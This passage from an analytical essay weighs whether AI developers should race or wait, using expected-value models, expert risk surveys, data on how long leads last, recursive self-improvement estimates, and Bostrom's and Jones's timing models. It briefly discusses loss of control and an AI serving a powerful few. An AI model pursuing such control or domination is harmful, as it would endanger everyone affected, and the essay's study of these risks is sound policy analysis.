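Gan estimates how much the audits might reduce the risk by making companies put more effort into safety. If every laboratory raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, far more than the accord requires, the racing laboratories would respond by moving all their remaining compute from customers to capability research. The risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent. With the common rule but safety research still at 5 percent, the risk would be 5.8 percent, so in this model a limit on speed reduces the risk far more than a fivefold increase in safety research.

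Better safety research has a similar drawback. If it became 25 percent more productive and laboratories kept the same pace, the risk would be 63 percent. But laboratories would use the added safety to go faster, and the risk would end up at 66 percent.

Gan does not model the audits, so a good auditor might prevent accidents in ways his figures miss. Outside auditors could also help firms pace themselves if they told competitors how far each company had got, which would shorten the period in which a company can pull ahead in secret. But the accord does not require companies to publish the audit results, and the reports go to each company's own board.

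## The facts the calculation needs

Gan had to assume most of the figures in his model, and the figures in the running example are only illustrative. But their true values are facts about AI, and researchers published evidence on several of them in 2025 and 2026.

### How likely a disaster is

The chance of disaster determines *s1* and *s2*. In the example, the world does better by racing than by waiting if the risk is below 30 percent. If waiting is worth 90 instead of 70, the risk has to be below 10 percent.

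AI Impacts regularly surveys researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Its 2023 round appeared as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts collected answers for the next round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Both rounds asked how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

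The table compares the answers with those from three other sources. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard nearly the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the views of its expert panel in May and June 2026. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers the MIT study of 272 experts mentioned earlier.

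| Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Harvard audience | Nearly the same | Median about 50% |
| Forecasting panel | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
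| Forecasting panel | AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |
| MIT panel | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

Much of the variation comes from what counts as a disaster, but wording matters even within one survey. IFLScience reports that between 38 and 51.4 percent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, gave the worst outcomes at least roughly a one-in-ten chance. The surveys' results on timing are even odder. In the latest round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines are as likely as not to do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098.

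Survey results also depend on who answers. AI Impacts received replies from only about 10 percent of the researchers it contacted in 2024, and it thinks employees of the leading companies are underrepresented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, so they were probably more worried about it than most people. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but this is only one person's estimate.

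The individual estimates also vary widely around the average. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1, 10 and 25 percent for a December 2024 survey that appears to be the same one. If these were the risks in the running example, racing would be better for the world than waiting at all three quartiles. For the more patient world, racing would be better at 1 percent, exactly equal to waiting at the median of 10 percent, and worse at 25 percent, so half the respondents would be on each side of the break-even point.

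These figures don't quite fit the formula, because the surveys ask about AI as a whole rather than one particular system. As a commenter on Hanania's article points out, a low estimate may reflect the hope that governments will ban or restrict dangerous systems. Such an estimate would understate the risk of going ahead. The estimates may also include harm from deliberate misuse, which testing for loss of control would do little to prevent. In a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, which Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes, 37.9 percent considered malicious use the main danger of the next ten years.

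### How much risk extra care removes

The decision about speed depends on how much safety a developer gives up by finishing sooner. In the example, the developer gives up four points of safety to raise its chance of winning by five points. It would break even if it gave up about 4.4 points of safety for the same gain.

Gan assumes that a month's head start improves the odds of winning his prize by about 7.5 percent. If the odds of finishing first improve at the same rate, five points correspond roughly to just under three months. The developer should then finish its tests if each month of testing removes more than about 1.6 points of risk. A six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced, would have to remove between two and three points to be justified.

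There is little direct evidence on that number. The closest comes from two scenarios by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one, it can match or beat the best people at mental and physical work. The experts' estimates of the risk by 2100 differ by eight percentage points between the two. Forecasters thought that rapid progress adds danger by leaving society less time to adapt, but the AI in the rapid scenario is also far more powerful, so the eight points don't measure the effect of speed alone.

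If they were, and the slow world reached the same capabilities ten years later, each month of delay would remove only about 0.07 points of risk. Gan's assumptions about safety research imply a reduction of about two points for each month that all three laboratories add to the racing pace, roughly thirty times as much. The developer's break-even point lies between these figures, so the developer can't tell from the evidence whether to finish its tests.

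Other sources either assume how much risk a pause would remove or measure something else. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a pause removes a 15 percent risk. They chose that figure by weighing the 5 percent median estimate for extinction against the higher estimates researchers give for broader kinds of catastrophe. It may be a reasonable guess at the total risk, but the surveys they cite do not show how much of that risk a pause would remove. The MIT panel expected cost-effective safeguards to lower every risk, but those safeguards are policies, and nobody has estimated how many months of work they are equivalent to.

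The value of waiting also depends on how much safer the system would become. If a few years of research would make a later system much safer, *n* and *N* should be high. If safety researchers would learn little until they could study the advanced system itself, waiting would mostly postpone the same risk, along with the benefits.

### How long leads last

The size of the gap between developers determines *f*. How quickly followers catch up affects *b*, since a developer that is only briefly behind may lose little by coming second.

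The research organisation Epoch AI combines models' results on different tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median lead of about seven weeks. These figures exaggerate how often companies overtake each other, because a company can also replace its own model.

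Followers are only months behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If Chinese laboratories had still released their models when they did, American developers could together have delayed every release since 2023 by just under four months without ever losing the lead. But Epoch AI's index compares released models, so it doesn't show what any developer has in private.

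Short leads affect the choice of speed in two opposite ways. When developers are close together, a few weeks can change who comes first, which makes hurrying more effective. But if the loser catches up within months, coming first is worth less, so the developer has less reason to cut safety. In the example, once *b* is above 75, the developer would even rather race than have everyone wait.

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI had the best model and by far the most users. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, points out that it should have been able to extend its lead if experience with users gave its programmers insights that rivals lacked, but its lead didn't grow. That is good evidence about chatbots but weaker evidence about a system that could do much of its maker's research.

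### Whether a lead can grow by itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the developer with the best system may also improve it fastest. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a process could keep accelerating without more researchers or computer chips. They multiply three quantities:

- how much extra research effort improves the efficiency of AI training
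- how much more capable AI adds to research effort
- how much more efficient training adds to capability

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1 percent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if their product is greater than 1.

They estimate the first quantity at about 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, so doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. The second must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means that each added point on the index must raise research productivity by at least about 15 percent.

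Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 percent per point.

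The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. One study they list puts the growth in training efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, which is below 9 percent. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster, the threshold goes back up.

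Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the process does not yet sustain itself but may be getting closer. In one comparison they cite, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. Too few chips for experiments, too little good data, or AI's lack of research judgement could still hold back progress.

A self-sustaining acceleration would make each month of a lead matter much more, though it wouldn't necessarily lengthen the lead, since the follower might reach the same stage a few months later. In Epoch's data, open-weight models are four months and eight points behind, or about two points a month, so a three-month lead currently amounts to about six points. If both developers progressed three times as fast, the same lead would be 18 points, which is more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus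 4.8.

If a leader could use such a gap to stop or buy out its rival, *b* would be lower and the developer would have more reason to hurry. Cunningham and colleagues add that a sudden jump in capability would leave less time to prepare safeguards, so *s1* and *s2* might fall as well.

### What the winner could do with its lead

If winning means domination, *b* is close to 0 for a rival that would be at the winner's mercy. If winning means a few years of good sales, *b* may be close to *a*.

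In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power dominate another. To attack safely, a country would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or stop every missile fired in return. It couldn't rehearse either task under real conditions, and the enemy could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements, computers cut off from any network and other ways of delivering a bomb. So even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons.

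This is a strong argument against the most extreme version of winner-takes-all, but it applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons don't protect one company from another, or citizens from their own government. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That could make a safe win worth much less to the world, even if no country conquered another.

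Leaders' beliefs about AGI may affect the race as much as its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that a state might attack a rival's AI project because it feared a disarming first strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. A government with that fear would also treat *b* as close to 0 and race accordingly.

### How safe the rival is

At the starting values, neither winner is better for the world, so a one-point difference in safety would decide which one is. But the developer would rather win even if the rival's system were certain to be safe.

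Estimates of the risk from AI in general range from 1 to 25 percent, so they can't show whether one company is a few points safer than another. Jacob Coxon is one of the few people who have seen two leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, from the inside. The L.A. Times reported that when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said both were racing recklessly to build systems they could not fully control. His statement is evidence of risk at both companies but gives little help in ranking them. Miles Brundage likewise argues, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that competition already makes AI companies cut corners on safety and security.

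Governments would have similar trouble judging each other. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in the same collection that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell what it was doing. A developer also knows its own precautions much better than its rival's, and may assume the rival has none because it doesn't know of any.

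A mistake of that kind matters most when a developer uses its rival's recklessness to justify its own haste. In the example, the usual safety cut benefits the world only if the rival's system has less than a 36% chance of being safe, so the developer would have to show that the rival's system is more likely than not to cause a disaster.

### Changing one input at a time

The table shows the running example under different assumptions about the facts. Each cell gives the developer's answer first and the world's second, and bold marks answers that differ from those at the starting values. The last column is about the usual safety cut. The row on self-sustaining progress changes two quantities because an acceleration would probably affect both.

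| What changes | Is racing better than everyone waiting? | Who should win? | Is the safety cut worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No / yes | Developer / either | Yes / no |
| Risk of disaster is 10% | No / yes | Developer / either | Yes / no |
| Risk of disaster is 35% | No / **no** | Developer / either | **No** / no |
| The skipped tests are worth six points of safety | No / yes | Developer / either | **No** / no |
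| Delay makes later systems much safer (*n* = *N* = 90) | No / **no** | Developer / either | Yes / no |
| The developer is far ahead (*f* = 0.9) | **Yes** / yes | Developer / either | **No** / no |
| Progress sustains itself (*b* = 10, safety 0.65) | No / **no** | Developer / either | Yes / no |
| The winner dominates (*b* = 0, *A* = *B* = 50) | No / **no** | Developer / either | Yes / no |
| The winner gets only a commercial advantage (*b* = 80) | **Yes** / yes | Developer / either | **No** / no |
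| The rival is slightly safer (*s2* = 0.85) | No / yes | Developer / **rival** | Yes / no |
| The rival is reckless (*s2* = 0.3) | No / **no** | Developer / **developer** | Yes / **yes** |

Whether the safety cut benefits the developer changes easily because the cut originally gained it only 0.2 points. At a 35 percent risk, the same four points are a larger share of the remaining safety, so the cut no longer benefits the developer. Whether the cut benefits the world changes only in the last row, where the rival's system has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

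## The value judgements the calculation needs

Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to build. Building is better than waiting only if the chance of safety exceeds *N*/*A*, where *N* is the value of waiting and *A* is the value of a safe win, and both are value judgements. If the chance of safety is 0.8 and a safe win is worth 100, someone who values waiting at 70 would build and someone who values it at 90 would wait. Better estimates of the risk would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about what people stand to gain and lose.

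### Whose interests count

In the running example, waiting is worth 70 to the average person and a safe win is worth 100. Suppose the developer's country has 4 percent of the world's people, roughly the American share, and gets more than its share of the gains. A safe win is worth 220 to each of its citizens and 95 to each person elsewhere, so the average is still 100. The company is worth $1 trillion if it waits, $5 trillion if it wins safely and nothing after a disaster. Suppose also that future generations would add 900 points whether the system came now or later, unless a disaster kept them from existing.

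| Whose interests count | Waiting | Safe win | Safety level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' money | $1 trillion | $5 trillion | 0.20 |
| Citizens of the developer's country | 70 | 220 | 0.32 |
| All living people | 70 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Living people and future generations | 970 | 1,000 | 0.97 |

Shareholders could also die, so the first row describes a company that considers only their money. At a safety level of 0.5, the company and its country would gain by building, while everyone else would lose.

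Future generations raise the level because a disaster would destroy their 900 points and a safe win now would add nothing to them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-created the 2013 race model, calls counting future generations the impersonal perspective. He contrasts it with a person-affecting perspective, which considers only people who already exist. Defenders of the person-affecting perspective can say that someone who is never born has missed nothing, so the 900 points do not belong in the sum. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* argues against every view of this kind. It concludes that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would enjoy good lives, and that their prospects could give us a further reason to prevent extinction.

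Including future generations doesn't mean waiting for perfect safety, because something else could end humanity in the meantime. If waiting carried a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe that wiped out those generations, and a safe system would have prevented it, waiting would be worth 880 and the level would drop to 0.88. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In Binder's model, as Bostrom summarises it, the best time to build is when the proportional rate at which safety improves equals the rate of background danger. If that danger is 0.1 percent a year and the system has a 0.8 chance of being safe, people should wait as long as another year adds more than 0.08 percentage points of safety.

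### What delay costs people now alive

Bostrom takes the person-affecting perspective and reaches a very different answer. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a safe superintelligence to cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which works out at about 1,400 years. Building immediately then increases life expectancy if

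(1 − risk) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. In the notation used here, *N*/*A* is only 0.03. If superintelligence added just 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

But this compares building now with never building. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let *p* be the current risk of a disaster that kills everyone, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m0* today's death rate (1/40 a year) and *m1* the death rate after a safe launch (1/1,400). His formula for the best launch date implies that waiting is worthwhile as long as

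*p* · *r* > *m0* · (1 − *p*) − *m1*

The left side is the yearly fall in risk. The first term on the right counts people who die while waiting and would have survived a launch. The last term is a small credit for the ordinary life everyone else enjoys in the meantime. If the risk is 20 percent, people should wait only while research removes more than about 1.9 percentage points a year, 24 times as much as in the example of Binder's rule. That is 0.16 points a month, between the 0.07 points that the Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios might suggest and the two points that Gan's assumptions imply.

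The table gives the best delay by Bostrom's formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly. People don't need to wait long if safety improves very quickly, and they gain little by waiting if it hardly improves.

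People with different life expectancies would choose different launch dates. If the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, someone with 60 years left would wait about four years, and someone with ten years left would not wait. Bostrom adds that poor and sick people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay.

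The formula seems to overstate how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate of 1/40 implies that 2.5 percent of people, about 200 million, die in the first year. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population, because most people are far from the age at which they will die. With realistic death rates, the eight-month delay in the table becomes roughly ten years. Bostrom's 97 percent is unaffected, but his preference for short delays depends heavily on the constant death rate.

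The highest acceptable risk also depends on how much people discount the future. If they care 3 percent less about each successive year, the formulas in Bostrom's appendix lower it from 97 to 44 percent for a choice between launching now and never launching. He points out that discounting can favour an earlier launch if life would be much better afterwards.

In a later version, safety research becomes far more productive once researchers have the finished system to study. The best policy is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A developer with a lead could use some of it for such a pause. He also lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire, such as by driving research into secret or military programmes.

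### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from income instead of lifespan. He imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption of about $40,000. People should keep using the AI as long as that multiple is below 10, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. As they get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and eventually they should stop.

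When people should stop using the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4 percent. If the AI is twice as dangerous, they should never start under either value of *γ*.

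Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, 1 − *N*/*A*. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
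| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than any amount of money would. Jones explains that a lower death rate is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so its value doesn't fall as people get richer.

Like Bostrom's 97 percent, these figures assume that the choice is between developing the AI now and never developing it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay the AI until safety research can't reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in 2025, found that a pause was best in some cases.

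Ordinary medicine might also lengthen lives, without superintelligence. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter objects that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely medicine is to extend lives in the next 20 to 40 years. Bostrom replies that longevity research has been slow so far. He also tests a case where death rates fall sharply before launch, and finds that the optimal pause is then longer, especially if people discount the future little.

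### The reply on behalf of future generations

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects mainly that Bostrom leaves out the far future. He points out in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's own earlier work made it central to this subject. He also thinks that living people care about what happens after they die, so even a calculation confined to their interests should include some concern for later generations.

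A little concern for future generations changes the answer a great deal. One commenter in the forum discussion supposed that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, that sacrifice allows a delay of almost 11 years instead of eight months. The longer delay reduces the risk at launch from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

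Bostrom replies that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it is worth working out what each plausible view implies. He adds that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on the distant future. That is true, but as his critic in the discussion points out, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether they exist at all.

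Jones's results complicate the reply. When *γ* is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if the AI also halves the death rate, discounting less raises the highest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too and there would be more of them. This again assumes that death rates would never improve without AI. If medicine would have halved them 30 years later anyway, Jones's equations give a highest acceptable risk of about 14 percent.

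Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He recognises that many people would consider the first much worse, since the survivors of the second could still have descendants.

### How a limit on value changes the gamble

An expected value has no separate term for a dislike of risk, so the values assigned to the outcomes have to include it. People who dislike risk value the second half of a prize less than the first.

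The effect can be calculated from Jones's figures by setting today's American consumption at 1 and the value of living at that level at 6. If *γ* is 1, consuming 55 times as much is worth about 10, so a 40 percent risk of losing everything is acceptable, and a large enough fortune could justify almost any risk. If *γ* is 2, the value of consuming *c* times as much as today is 7 − 1/*c*. Even infinite wealth is worth only 7, so no amount of money justifies a risk above one in seven, or 14 percent. Jones's own limit is 7.1 percent because he assumes Americans would also get richer without AI.

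The same principle applies to years of life. If no life, however long, could be worth more than twice as much as another 40 years, nobody should accept more than a 50 percent risk of dying to live longer. Bostrom allows for only a mild dislike of risk, using a *γ* of 0.26 for years of life, taken from health economics. Applying that number directly to lifespans lowers the acceptable risk only from his 97 percent to about 93 percent. It would also mean that people should accept a 40 percent chance of dying today to double the years they have left, which I doubt many would do.

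A limit on value justifies less caution for poor people than for rich people. With *γ* at 2, a person who consumes $80,000 a year should take at most a 7 percent risk for unlimited wealth. A person who consumes $8,000 should take up to 71 percent, because life at that level of consumption is worth only 2 on a scale that ends at 7. Jones notes that poor people would be more willing to gamble on AI than rich people. The case for taking the risk therefore depends heavily on whether the poor would share in the gains, and a cautious policy based on the preferences of rich countries may not suit everyone else.

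Another objection is that a limit on how much money can benefit one person does not limit the value of more people or longer lives. Someone who thinks these can add value indefinitely will still accept a large risk for a large enough prize. But someone who values future people this way would also count a disaster as a far greater loss.

### How bad a rival's safe win is

Developers who agree about risk may still disagree about *b*, the value of a rival's safe win. Part of that disagreement is about what the rival would do with its system, which is a question of fact. The rest is about how good or bad the result would be.

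Enmity exceeds 1 when the developer considers a rival's safe win worse than disaster. The table shows how much safety the developer in the running example would give up for speed if the rival's safety stayed at 0.8 and the rate of exchange between safety and speed stayed the same.

| Value of the rival's safe win | Enmity | Best chance of winning | Developer's safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
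| 40 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| −50 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

In the first row, the developer slows down to make its system safer. In the last, it keeps cutting safety until it is certain to win, even though its system is then more likely than not to cause a disaster. The developer in the last row would also want the rival's system to be unsafe. At its original speed, raising the rival's safety from 0.8 to 0.9 would lower the developer's expected value from 20 to 17.5, so it would have a reason to withhold safety research from the rival.

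The case for low enmity is that people everywhere want many of the same things. A safe system could cure cancer no matter who built it, and people who survive have some chance of changing how they are governed.

Others expect much worse. One participant in the forum discussion thinks the most likely failure is an AI that serves a powerful few, who could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another answers that nobody would need servants if machines did everything better. The reply is that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake. *Nick Bostrom*, another forum post about the paper, gives "permanent, total victory for my ideological enemies" as an example of a bad ending that people can imagine.

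A developer with enmity above 1 has to believe that everybody's death would be better than life under the rival. It makes that judgement partly on behalf of people who already live under the rival's government and show no sign of preferring death. It could answer that advanced AI would make oppression worse and impossible to escape, but it would need strong evidence that this rival would use a safe system that way.

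Great hostility also makes an agreement more valuable. If each side values the other's win at −50, an even race at the starting safety level is worth 20 to each, and waiting is worth 70. But trust becomes harder, because at a safety level of 0.65 a developer would have to be 91 percent sure, instead of 80 percent, that its rival would hold back.

### Whether people have to agree to the risk

The calculation so far assumes that a gamble is acceptable if its expected value is high enough. Many people think that a developer also needs permission from those it puts at risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who asks three passengers whether to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström expects the passengers to refuse.

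This is a poor bet as well as a reckless one, since 1 percent of 40 remaining years is almost five months. Surgery separates the two issues better, because a surgeon needs a competent patient's consent even for an operation that would greatly increase the patient's life expectancy. In the forum discussion, a critic uses Bostrom's analogy against him because his model calculates when to operate without requiring the patient's consent.

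Averages can also hide how gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Another commenter points out that this would permit an outcome in which 97 percent of people died and the other 3 percent lived for 1,400 years, since the average would be 42 years, which is better than 40. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.

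Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts they would give it, because he thinks most people would find it absurd to accept any real risk of human extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but Bostrom concedes that very few people sign up to have their bodies frozen after death, even though he thinks the technique may already work.

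One objection to majority consent is that older voters could approve a launch that younger people would rather delay, and neither children nor future generations could vote. A more basic objection is that nobody consents to dying of cancer during a delay. If building requires consent and waiting does not, the rule favours the status quo, in which 62 million people die every year.

The usual answer is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A doctor may not kill one patient to save two others. Governments impose some risks without asking each person, such as when they license power stations, but those risks are usually small, and officials answer to the public for them. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 82 million expected deaths. No government has a mandate from most of the people who would bear that risk; the United States government, for example,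 could represent about 4 percent of them.

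## The argument that a careful developer should lead

Many people who build advanced AI also think it is dangerous. Their usual defence is that somebody will build it anyway, and that the world is safer if the winner is a careful company like theirs. If they are right, the developer's interest and the world's interest coincide, because the developer helps everyone by winning. The full argument has five premises:

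1. Someone will build the system whether or not this developer does.
2. This developer is more likely than its rivals to build it safely.
3. Its taking part raises its chance of winning by enough to outweigh any extra speed and danger it brings to the whole race.
4. It will spend a lead on safety.
5. Most of the gains from its safe win will reach other people.

Anthropic is the best-known developer to reason roughly this way. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he explained that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic because they believed it could "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without the company. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In his "race to the top", Anthropic is supposed to set an example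 of good practices that other companies copy. But he also insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so the plan includes staying ahead of some rivals.

Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument about nations in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* quotes his prediction that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and his warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

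The premises fit together in one inequality. Let *s2* be the rival's safety level if the developer stays out, and *t* the rival's safety level if the developer takes part. The world gains from the developer's taking part if

*f* · *A* · *s1* + (1 − *f*) · *B* · *t* > *B* · *s2*

The argument assumes that someone else would build the system. Otherwise, the right side would be the value of waiting instead of *B* · *s2*. The argument also assumes that *s1* is higher than *s2* and stays high when the developer is ahead, that *t* is not much lower than *s2*, and that *A* is large enough compared with *B*.

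### Would someone else build it?

Other valuable technologies besides genetic modification of people have also advanced slowly. Grace points out that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. These cases count against the idea that economic forces make every useful technology inevitable. They are weaker evidence about AI, because several rich companies are already building it and their progress is only months apart.

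*Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that nations had not yet begun a race to AGI. Its evidence was that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were open to anyone. That evidence is now dated, and according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slower pace, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

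How much the system would be delayed if one developer left depends on how many close rivals that developer has. If ten equally good laboratories were competing, one could leave without much effect on the date. But Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. If so, and either company left, the other would have no close rival and less reason to hurry, so the system might still arrive, but later. A developer that argues someone else would build the system anyway therefore has to estimate how much sooner the system will arrive because of its own work.

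Being replaceable also doesn't remove a developer's responsibility. Suppose three laboratories each build a dangerous system, and each can truthfully say that the other two would have done so without it. If a disaster follows, no single laboratory could have prevented it by holding back, but the three together could have. Philosophers discuss the same puzzle with a firing squad, in which every soldier can say that the prisoner would have died anyway, yet few people conclude that nobody killed him.

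Someone who judges actions only by their effects can reply that a replaceable developer does no harm by building, but by the same reasoning it does no good, so being replaceable gives it no reason to build. Being replaceable also excuses only the harm that a replacement would have done. If the replacement's system would have had a 0.8 chance of being safe, and the developer lowers its own system's chance from 0.8 to 0.76 in order to win, the developer is responsible for all four extra percentage points of risk.

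### Can every developer be the safest?

If three developers each believe that their system is safer than the other two, at least two of them are wrong. They may all be sincere, since each knows much more about its own precautions than about its rivals'. People who expected to build AI less safely than the existing companies would also have had little reason to start another one, so the companies in the race are not a random sample.

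Optimism also affects who moves first. If any one of several people can act on behalf of everybody, the person who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. This is known as the unilateralist's curse, and it can happen even when nobody is selfish or unusually careless.

Suppose the system in the running example has a true 0.65 chance of being safe, so the world would do better to wait. Five developers estimate that chance independently, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Building starts to look better than waiting when the estimate is above 0.7. Each developer has a 31 percent chance of making an estimate that high, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 84 percent. The estimates are correct on average, but the highest of the five averages about 0.77.

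If the developers pooled their judgements and built only when at least three of the five thought it worthwhile, the chance of a mistake would fall to 17 percent. So a developer that is more confident than its equally well-informed rivals should treat their doubts as evidence against its own estimate. In a commercial race, however, it may never learn of those doubts, since a worried company may keep building only because the others do. The example also exaggerates the benefit of pooling if developers rely on the same research and so make the same errors.

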